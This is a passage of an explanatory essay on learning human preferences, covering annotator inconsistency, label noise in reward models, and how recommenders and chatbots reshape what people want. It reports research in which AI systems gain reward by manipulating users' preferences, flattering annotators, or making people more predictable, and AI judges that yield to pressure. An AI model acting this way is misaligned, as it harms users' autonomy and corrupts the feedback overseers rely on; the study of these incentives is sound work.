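Some people also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 64 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened at the swaps whether or not they reported them. In a Singaporean experiment, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people reported 17% of the swaps at once. By the end of the task, 37.5% of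 participants had reported a swap, and this rose to 75% when the researchers asked whether there had been any problems. Nine of Wu's participants also described the swaps afterwards, though they had not objected to any of them.

People who miss a change to their answer may still have an opinion of their own. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate faces from 1 to 10 and then altered three of each person's ratings by three points. People caught 107 of the 264 changes. The researchers later told them that some ratings had been altered and asked for the originals. People gave the altered rating less than 3% of the time and came within a point of their original rating about 85% of the time. Those who had missed a change were not significantly worse at this than those who had caught it. They may have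 been rating the face afresh instead of remembering, but that would be even better evidence of a steady opinion.

Using AI models as judges does not avoid the problem. Wu told 15 models, without pressing them, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu pressed models to reconsider a choice, the typical model changed it 91% of the time. None of the 15 was among the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so newer ones may be harder to sway.

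### Asking the same person again

Wu also found that participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. But two people can disagree because each firmly prefers a different response. Testing whether one person's label is reliable requires asking that person again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices:

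| First judgement | Pairs | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| One answer slightly better | 29 | 59% |
| One answer much better | 46 | 74% |
| All | 75 | 68% |

These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, and the true figure for slight preferences could plausibly be between about 40% and 75%. People could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes were probably ties rather than reversals.

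A repeat rate of 68% can arise when 20% of the labels, rather than 32%, go against the annotator's own leaning. If each person leans towards one answer in every pair and follows that leaning 80% of the time, both judgements will follow it 64% of the time and both will go against it 4% of the time, which makes 68% in total. For the strong preferences, the share of labels that go against the annotator's leaning would be about one in seven.

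### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much damage wrong labels cause. Using HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, Wu flipped a random share of the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one, and trained reward models on the result. The test used 8,552 other pairs with their labels left alone. Accuracy was the share of these pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score. The table gives results for the smaller of two models:

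| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently than by a model trained on unflipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Wu also measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Flipping 16% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it in the larger one, while accuracy barely changed.

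The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. As in the lunch example, if 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the gap between the scores is about 1. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, A will have about 61.5 votes and the gap will halve to 0.47, but A will still come first. Accuracy depends only on which answer comes first, so with enough data it should barely fall until nearly half of the labels are wrong. A reward model can therefore rank most answers correctly despite many random errors. However, narrower gaps are easier for other errors to reverse, which is probably why even 10% of flipped labels changed the ranking of so many pairs.

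In a further test, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests. A model trained on 50% flipped labels chose no better than chance, because labels with a 50% chance of being flipped contain no more information than coin tosses. Wu also found that this model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. Even random scores would show this pattern, since the highest of 64 is usually higher than the highest of two, but a developer could mistake it for better choices. More worryingly, the model tended to give longer answers higher scores, although the labels did not favor them.

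Large errors can go unnoticed. Wu mentions a bug in the scores of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. People found the bug only when they inspected the data by hand, months after the release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

Errors concentrated on close calls are more harmful than random ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels where the scores were closest, the smaller model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the clearest pairs. This result matters because people seem least likely to repeat their weak preferences. However, it is a worst case, because Wu flipped every close pair, whereas an undecided annotator would pick each side about half the time. The result also can't be compared directly with the estimate of one wrong label in five, since HH-RLHF's labels already contained errors before Wu flipped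 any.

Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer are more dangerous than random errors, which tend to cancel out. If undecided annotators tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four kinds, according to how much they reveal about what the person wants. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, in which the same person sometimes rated the same answer more than once:

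| Kind of response | The answer, and one person's ratings of it out of 100 | What to do with such responses |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude them or give them less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact (a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it) | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
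| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | Use them for training |

The last example is a borderline one, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as a real attitude that has not yet settled.

The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. These figures don't show how common each kind is, because they looked only at inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on their view of what a person could care about. They assumed nobody has a real preference about a reply to "Hello", so they counted every inconsistency about greetings as a non-attitude. Yet people gave these ratings during conversations, and a greeting might seem better or worse depending on what came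 before it.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four checks for sorting responses more systematically. Asking the same question again later can expose non-attitudes, and rewording it can expose constructed preferences. Reversing the order of the two answers catches people who favour whichever comes first. The last check is to find out how people interpret the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Both could answer consistently enough to pass the other three checks, even though they are answering different questions. Detecting this takes interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items.

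A test that rewords a question is informative only if it also repeats the question unchanged. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used these data to test rewording. Three pairs of requests seemed to mean the same thing in different words, and in 17% of cases a person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

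But nobody rated the same words twice, so the differences could come from the wording or from lapses of attention. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so the wording probably mattered there. Two requests about testing an app's security averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. The wording had no general effect in that case, and many of the differences might have been just as large if people had rated the same sentence twice.

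### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points. The details make the case for removing these annotators weaker than it appears from these figures.

The researchers split the annotators at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They then simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five people and taking a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 requests. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to combine them. The 13 points are the difference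 between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. Most of the requests were also deliberately borderline, which makes verdicts easy to reverse.

A bigger problem is what "inconsistent" means here. PluriHarms asked each question once, so nobody could contradict an earlier answer. The researchers instead grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

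inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were drawn at random

Someone who gives similar ratings to everything within a theme therefore counts as consistent. Suppose Anna and Ben rate three requests about animals, ranging from a harmless question to a demand for graphic cruelty. Anna gives them 5, 50 and 95, and Ben gives them 90, 90 and 95. If both use the whole scale for other themes, Ben will count as consistent and Anna will not, even if she would give the same ratings next week. She may be paying more attention than Ben to the differences between the requests.

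This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators judged requests more harshly, since a person who rates everything in a theme near 100 has little room to vary. In that case, removing the other annotators would mostly remove lenient opinions rather than noise, leaving a stricter standard.

Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms on the view that disagreement between raters is informative. They found that people with more experience of online abuse rated requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and people with more education rated them as less harmful. Such traits explained only 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, but this still suggests that some of the disagreement was systematic.

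Annotators who disagree with others may still be sure of their own judgments. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times higher when the sentences were ambiguous, yet annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on those items than on clear ones. With only four annotators, this is modest evidence that someone can consistently hold a minority view.

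Even a true retest would be a poor reason to remove an annotator entirely. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, inconsistency varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators. Someone may have no settled view about financial advice but a firm one about child safety, and removing that person discards their answers on both. Individual scores would also be unreliable. The researchers suggest repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator. With 20 items, someone who repeats 70% of their answers in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%, so a strict cut-off would remove many people by chance.

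It makes more sense to keep the annotators and give less weight to the kinds of question on which repeated answers disagree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did something similar, testing its model only on strong preferences after finding that slight ones were unreliable. This also has a drawback, because a weak preference is still a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by their measures would improve a reward model.

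### Separating stable preferences from the rest

Researchers can find out how much of a rating is stable by dividing the variance in ratings by source. The method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes the theory as a way to measure how well a score from one set of conditions predicts the scores that other, equally acceptable conditions would produce.

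Suppose that people in several separate online communities rate the same set of chatbot answers, and that everyone can see earlier ratings from their own community. The researchers have assigned people to communities at random. The ratings differ from one answer to another for five reasons, and the shares here are invented:

| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Shared opinion: some answers appeal to nearly everyone | 20% |
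| Personal taste: a person steadily likes an answer more or less than others do | 25% |
| Group history: early ratings happened to favour some answers in this community | 15% |
| Wording: the way the question is put favours some answers | 15% |
| Occasion: mood, attention and slips | 25% |

As with the repeated film ratings, the correlation between two sets of ratings is the share of variance they have in common, provided these sources are independent. Comparing different sets therefore reveals the shares one at a time:

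| The two sets of ratings | What they have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same wording, a week apart | Everything except occasion | 0.75 |
| Same person, different wording, a week apart | Shared opinion, personal taste, group history | 0.60 |
| Two people in one community, different wording | Shared opinion, group history | 0.35 |
| Two people in separate communities, different wording | Shared opinion | 0.20 |

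The first correlation is 0.25 below 1 because of the effect of occasion. Changing the wording lowers the correlation by another 0.15. Comparing two people, instead of one person with herself, removes the effect of personal taste and lowers it by another 0.25. Taking the two people from separate communities removes the effect of group history and lowers it by another 0.15. The remaining correlation reflects shared opinion. This last step is a multiple-worlds experiment, and repeating or rewording within one community cannot replace it.

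Researchers who study faces have made part of this comparison with real ratings. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated unfamiliar faces twice. When they rated gender, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with each other and 0.79 with other people's, so most of the stable variation was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Subtracting the second from the first attributes about 25% of the variance in dominance ratings to personal taste, and the 38% that wasn't stable was noise. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) cites research that attributes about half of the variance in attractiveness ratings to personal taste. These shares depend on what people are asked to rate, so a developer can't take them from another dataset.

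In the invented example, shared opinion and personal taste account for 45% of the variance, which a system could in principle have learned before any community formed. Another 15% comes from group history. Nobody could have known this part in advance, but it may matter to people now if they have really come to like what their community favours. The remaining 40% comes from wording and occasion and is not evidence of any lasting preference.

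### What an ordinary dataset leaves out

Most training data would not allow any of these comparisons, because each annotator answers each question once, in one wording, and all the annotators share one social history. At best, several people rate the same answers. If the wording affects everyone alike, their ratings in the invented example will have a correlation of 0.50, of which 0.20 comes from shared opinion, 0.15 from group history and 0.15 from the wording.

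Only 20% of the variance is shared preference, and another 25% is individuals' own steady tastes. A developer might instead conclude that half of the variance is human preference and dismiss the rest, including those individual tastes, as noise. Adding more annotators of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.50 more precise. If a single person judges each answer, which is all the standard method requires, the developer cannot calculate that estimate at all.

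Repeating one question many times can make ratings seem to reflect stable opinions more closely than they do. If everyone in the example rated each answer ten times with the question worded the same way, differences between occasions would almost average out, and a second set of averages would correlate at 0.97 with the first. Yet stable opinions would account for only 58% of the variance in these averages, because the effects of wording and group history would remain. Using ten different wordings would raise this to 70%. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same point about AI judges, that running a model repeatedly on one prompt shows only how consistent it is on that prompt.

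Real data would be less tidy than the example. Wording may affect some people more than others, and separating that effect from personal taste requires testing several wordings, each more than once. Some people also give higher ratings to everything. They may like everything more or just use the scale differently, as *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out. Real changes of mind between two sessions also count towards occasion, and separating them out requires a third session, as in the interviews that Converse analysed.

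Most developers can afford the cheaper checks. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to an annotation budget of $5,000. Even so, Chew and colleagues note that datasets in which the same people judge the same items more than once are rare, and recommend collecting more.

Group history is much harder to measure. Most paid annotators never see one another's ratings, so they may not influence each other during the work. But before they start, they have read many of the same websites and used many of the same chatbots. An experiment with separate groups can detect only influence that begins after the groups form. Anything annotators had already absorbed from a common culture would be the same in every group and look like shared opinion in all four comparisons.

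## What happens when the system changes the preferences it learns?

Recommender systems and chatbots are part of the common culture that annotators absorb before they start work, so an AI system may learn preferences that earlier systems helped to form. The same can happen within a single product, such as a video website that predicts what people want to watch, shows them more of it, and then learns from what they watched. The website's data then includes the effects of its own recommendations, but doesn't show which choices they influenced.

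Suppose that two canteens have identical diners, and that each uses a program to forecast what share of them will take the soup. If the forecast is above 50%, the kitchen puts the soup at the front of the counter, where 70% of diners take it. Otherwise it goes at the back, where 30% do. Each week the program replaces its forecast with the share it has just observed:

| | First forecast | Position of soup | Share taking soup | Second forecast | Share taking soup |
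|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen A | 60% | Front | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Canteen B | 40% | Back | 30% | 30% | 30% |

From the second week on, both forecasts are exactly right. A researcher who saw only canteen B's records would conclude that most people there don't want soup, and ten more years of records would confirm it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because it thinks the applicant is likely to default, and the higher rate makes a default more likely.

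They write D(θ) for the data that people produce while a model with settings θ is in use. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ*)

Here ℓ measures the model's error on a piece of data Z. No other available model would have done better than a stable model on the data that arose under it, so retraining on those data gives the same model. In the canteens, forecasts of 70% and 30% are both stable.

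Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and a small change to the model has only a small effect on people. The canteens don't meet the second condition, because raising the forecast from 50% to 51% moves the soup from the back of the counter to the front. Such jumps also occur in practice, as when school counsellors give students extra attention depending on whether a predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

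If the kitchen instead moved the soup gradually, the starting forecast might not matter. Suppose the share of people taking soup is always 20% plus half the forecast. A first forecast of 60% leads to 50%, then 45%, then 42.5%, and a first forecast of 10% leads to 25%, then 32.5%, then 36.3%. Both sequences approach 40%, where the forecast equals the share taking soup. But 40% still doesn't measure how much these people like soup, because a kitchen with a different rule for placing dishes would arrive at a different number.

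A forecast can also undermine itself, as when a warning of a long queue keeps people away. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this reason. Perdomo proved that one can always find forecasts that match what happens on average, even allowing for their own effects, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range. Sometimes this requires choosing between two forecasts at random. A system can therefore be right about outcomes it influences, but this is a problem for value learning because being right no longer shows that the system has learned what people wanted beforehand.

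### When the reward itself can change

The diners in the two canteens may have the same tastes and take whatever is nearest. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a deeper kind of influence, in which the system changes what a person wants.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores everything the system does. In their model, the person can be in different cognitive states, which include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same action can therefore earn different scores depending on which state's reward function is used.

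Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The first time it shows him some, he rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later helping at +100. If doing nothing earns 0, the total over H steps of conspiracy content is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

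This comes to −100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three and 800 over ten. A system that maximises the total should therefore convert Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, even though Bob at the start would never want it to. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment.

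The result doesn't depend on Bob becoming an enthusiast. If he rated each later helping at only +1, the system would still earn more reward by influencing him once it planned more than 101 steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back to the first. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the system could have earned without changing them, influencing them always earns more total reward over a long enough period.

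The example may seem alarming only because conspiracy theories are bad. Carroll and colleagues accept that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose a system persuades a man who is afraid of water to take swimming lessons, and he hates the first one and loves the rest. The rewards are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would say the system helped him. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. Reward numbers alone therefore cannot settle whether a change was good for someone, and a system that learns only those numbers cannot distinguish Bob's case from the swimmer's.

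### Locking preferences in

A natural remedy is to judge everything by the preferences Bob had when the system first learned them. This protects him if he disliked conspiracy theories then. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him such content, and to draw him back in if he later loses interest on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because the system will have kept him interested in conspiracy theories and he will ask for more.

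They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user named Charlie while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Lock-in is worse if preferences depend partly on chance. In the experiment by Macy and colleagues, the first few people to answer largely decided which party supported a new proposal. If a system learned people's opinions at the end of one of the experiment's worlds and then kept them from changing, it would preserve party positions that arose largely by chance.

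Judging by people's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that satisfies this ambition turns him into someone who hates being a poet and rates every later step at −10.

Making the system short-sighted isn't enough either. A recommender that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because the first step lowers the reward by 100. But it would also favour clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people trust the website less later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

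### Eight answers to the question of whose preferences count

Suppose Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. The assistant cannot satisfy both versions of Alice. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for such cases:

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards converting Bob over more than two steps |
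| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Locks preferences in, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Cannot help people improve on how they would have developed anyway, and can still make Derek a poet |
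| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
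| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Under ParetoUD, the system may act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, it must choose one for which no other passing policy is better for some versions and worse for none. This protects Bob, but only by making the system do nothing, because the original Bob would rate any policy that shows him conspiracy content below having no system.

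Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective because annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or hides a weakness has by then already influenced the judgement that decides its score. The paper also lists RLHF under myopic reward, so the comparison is only approximate, but neither objective removes the incentive to influence annotators' judgement.

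Two of the eight rules depend on how the person would have developed without the system. This is hard to determine when chance plays a part, because there may be no single answer to what Bob would have wanted. The model represents his development as a set of possible histories, each with its own probability, and a system influences Bob if it changes those probabilities. Researchers can't detect such a change from one person's history. As with the songs in Music Lab, they would have to compare many similar people, some of whom did not use the system.

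These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they do not show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assumed that the system already knows every version of the person's preferences and how its actions affect them, which makes the task easier than it is in reality. But their model gives Bob no way to say directly that he does not want anyone to change him. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do so.

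### Making people easier to predict

Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, argued in 2019 that systems trained simply to satisfy people's future preferences will influence people to become easier to satisfy. Similarly, a system rewarded for predicting people correctly can earn more reward by making them easier to predict.

A system has a stronger incentive to steer people when their choices are unpredictable. If Maria takes soup on half of all days and nothing in the canteen's data predicts which days, the system's forecasts will be right 50% of the time, however much data it collects. If it can nudge her into taking soup on 90% of days, its forecasts will be right 90% of the time. When the errors come from chance, or from preferences that people haven't formed yet, the system can improve its forecasts only by influencing what people choose. People with no settled preference are probably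 also the easiest to influence.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how this works with a single forecast. Suppose the canteen's screen shows Maria a forecast of how likely she is to take soup. If it shows 50%, she takes soup 70% of the time, and every extra 10 points in the forecast add 2 points to that. The two numbers match at 75%, because 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75. Yet a forecast of 83% has a smaller average squared error:

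| Forecast shown | How often Maria takes soup | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The second forecast is about six points too high, but it makes Maria's choices slightly less variable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. In general, if she leans μ above 50% and the forecast affects her with strength ε, the forecast that matches her behaviour is μ/(1 − ε) above 50%, while the one with the smallest error is μ/(1 − 2ε) above 50%. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

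The gain is tiny in this case but can be much larger. Perdomo describes a group that follows its forecast almost exactly. The share choosing an option is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is right on average but explains none of the variance in people's choices. The average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. A forecaster who always predicts 0%, or always 100%, has an error of only 0.01, because 99% of people then do as predicted. The most accurate forecasts in this example make nearly everyone choose the same option, and they are equally accurate whichever option that is. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) had already shown that a stable model can be the least accurate one available once each model's effects are included.

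A program that simply retrains on its latest data has no incentive to exaggerate. It treats the data as fixed and looks for the forecast that best fits how people are already behaving, so it would settle on 75% for Maria. But a company that tests several versions on its users and keeps the one with the lowest error would keep the exaggerating version, even if nobody knew why it did better. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that methods for reaching stable points may favour models whose data vary less.

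Some researchers have tried to make people's judgements more predictable. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies annotators' comparisons of a system's behaviour, such as the video clips Christiano and colleagues used. An annotator might prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward, or the one in which it makes better decisions given where it started. A reward model has to assume one of these criteria, and will misinterpret answers based on the other. The researchers therefore try to influence annotators to use the criterion the model assumes. This need not change what annotators want the robot to achieve, and could make their answers more informative. But changing their goals could also increase their agreement with the model, so higher agreement does not show whether their goals have changed.

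### Ratings that follow the prediction

Showing people a predicted rating can improve a recommender's measured accuracy without improving its estimates of their preferences. The noise in Maria's film ratings, about 0.42 stars, normally limits how well any system can predict them. Suppose she sees the prediction first and moves her rating a quarter of the way towards it. Every measured error then shrinks by a quarter. The lowest possible error falls to 0.32 stars, and a poor system's error falls from 0.66 stars to about half a star.

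Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether showing people a predicted rating affects the rating they give. On MovieLens, a film recommendation website, they randomly raised some predictions, lowered others and left the rest unchanged. People's ratings moved in the same direction as the changes, so they tended to follow the prediction whether or not it was accurate. Users could also detect systems that manipulated predictions, which might limit how far a website could shift ratings this way.

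Sami (2009), in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a university lecture on recommender systems, reports that about 60% of ratings stayed the same when people rated a film again, and that this share rose when they saw an accurate prediction. They may have copied the prediction, or it may have reminded them of what they thought. In either case, a website that shows predictions will make its users look more consistent than they otherwise would.

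People had seen some of these films long before, so they may have used the prediction to fill gaps in their memory. But that cannot be the whole explanation. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a research talk, reports that displayed recommendations affected ratings even when people gave them immediately after consuming the product, and also changed how much people were willing to pay. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* describes three laboratory experiments on this question, some of them with television programmes.

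The shift in ratings may mostly be a change in how people report their opinions. The experiments of Ariely and colleagues showed that an irrelevant number, such as a social security number, can change the price people will pay while their order of preference stays the same, and a displayed prediction is much more relevant. Maria might enjoy a film exactly as much as before and still give it an extra half star. Even then, a system that learns from ratings is harmed, because the distorted ratings contaminate its inputs and make its later recommendations worse, as *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out. The paper proposes, among other remedies, adjusting ratings afterwards, which works only if the system keeps a record of what it showed each person.

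### Switching an algorithm on and off

Stronger evidence that a system can change people's opinions comes from the social network X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid American users to keep to one of two feed settings, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed reordered posts and added some from accounts they did not follow. The researchers worked without X's cooperation. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

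Before the experiment, 24% of the participants had used the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one. This let the researchers measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off:

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
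| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects were all statistically significant for switching on and all insignificant for switching off. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimate for switching off was 0.02, and it was precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 back the other way.

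The experiment didn't test whether people who went back to the chronological feed kept their new opinions, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off were a separate group who had been using it before the experiment began. Those who started on the chronological feed had also made some effort to choose it, so they may have differed in ways that made them respond more strongly. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits changed the results little, but the researchers acknowledge that unrecorded traits could explain part of the asymmetry.

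Another explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Going back to the chronological feed would not have removed those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that people had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than in those of people who had not. The chronological feed had become path-dependent, because what it showed people now depended on whether they had used the algorithm. A system that inferred people's interests from the accounts they followed would be learning partly from what the algorithm had shown them.

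Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification, hostility towards the other party or wellbeing. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, so the algorithm seems to have strengthened existing leanings more than it reversed them. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this fits their result, because that experiment only switched the algorithm off. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine have also found little evidence that their algorithms trap people in filter bubbles.

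The experiment shows that a feed algorithm can change opinions, but not that it did so to make people more predictable. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so the political effects may have been a by-product of promoting popular content. They may also have reflected the preferences of X's owner, as Gauthier and colleagues note. To test for the incentive, researchers would need to know whether the users whose opinions changed also became easier to predict or more profitable, and whether X's training rewarded that.

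### After talking to a chatbot

A feed chooses among posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument for each person. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, the opposite of what happened to Bob. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting effects on moral values as well. If that finding holds up and extends to broad commitments such as honesty or security, the systems meant to learn what people want can influence even the steadiest part of it.

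Chatbots can also change how much people want to use chatbots. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for future conversations of this kind. According to the paper's full title, such support shifts preferences even when people have not chosen it. Participants made the later choice immediately after one short conversation, so the two experiments cannot show whether the change lasted.

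Even a short-lived change of this kind would mislead a company that learns from usage. If people who try a chatbot for emotional support then return to it more often, the company's records will show a growing demand for emotional support from AI. Some of those people may have discovered something they really prefer, while others may have got into a habit they would not have chosen beforehand. The company can't distinguish the two from its records unless it also knows what similar people who never tried the chatbot wanted.

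## What could a system aim at when preferences are not settled in advance?

If an AI system could follow people's preferences as they form, perhaps it would hardly matter that nobody can predict them. A waiter cannot predict in October what Maria will order in March, but he doesn't need to, because she will tell him when she sits down.

### When a helper can simply respond

This works well when choices are small, frequent and easy to reverse. Suppose the canteen serves Maria one of two dishes every day, and each day there is a 1% chance that her preference between them switches. A kitchen that serves whatever she preferred yesterday will be wrong on only 1% of days, and it needs no theory of why her tastes change. But suppose the kitchen has to order a whole year's ingredients on the first day. Even if it knows what she prefers that morning, it will serve the wrong dish on about 40% of the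 next 250 working days, because after a few months her original preference barely predicts her current one.

Many important decisions, like the year's order, have to be made long before the people affected have formed the preferences they will use to judge the choice. Examples include the site of a reservoir and the terms of a pension scheme.

Waiting for preferences to form also fails when the system's own actions determine which ones emerge. A system that answers the same new political question for millions of people, in the first week anyone asks it, is in the position of the early respondents in Macy's survey, whose opinions largely determined which party took which side. It cannot wait to find out what people think, because its answers are among the first they hear. The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories also showed that a system that faithfully serves whatever someone wants at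 each moment can still gain by changing what they want.

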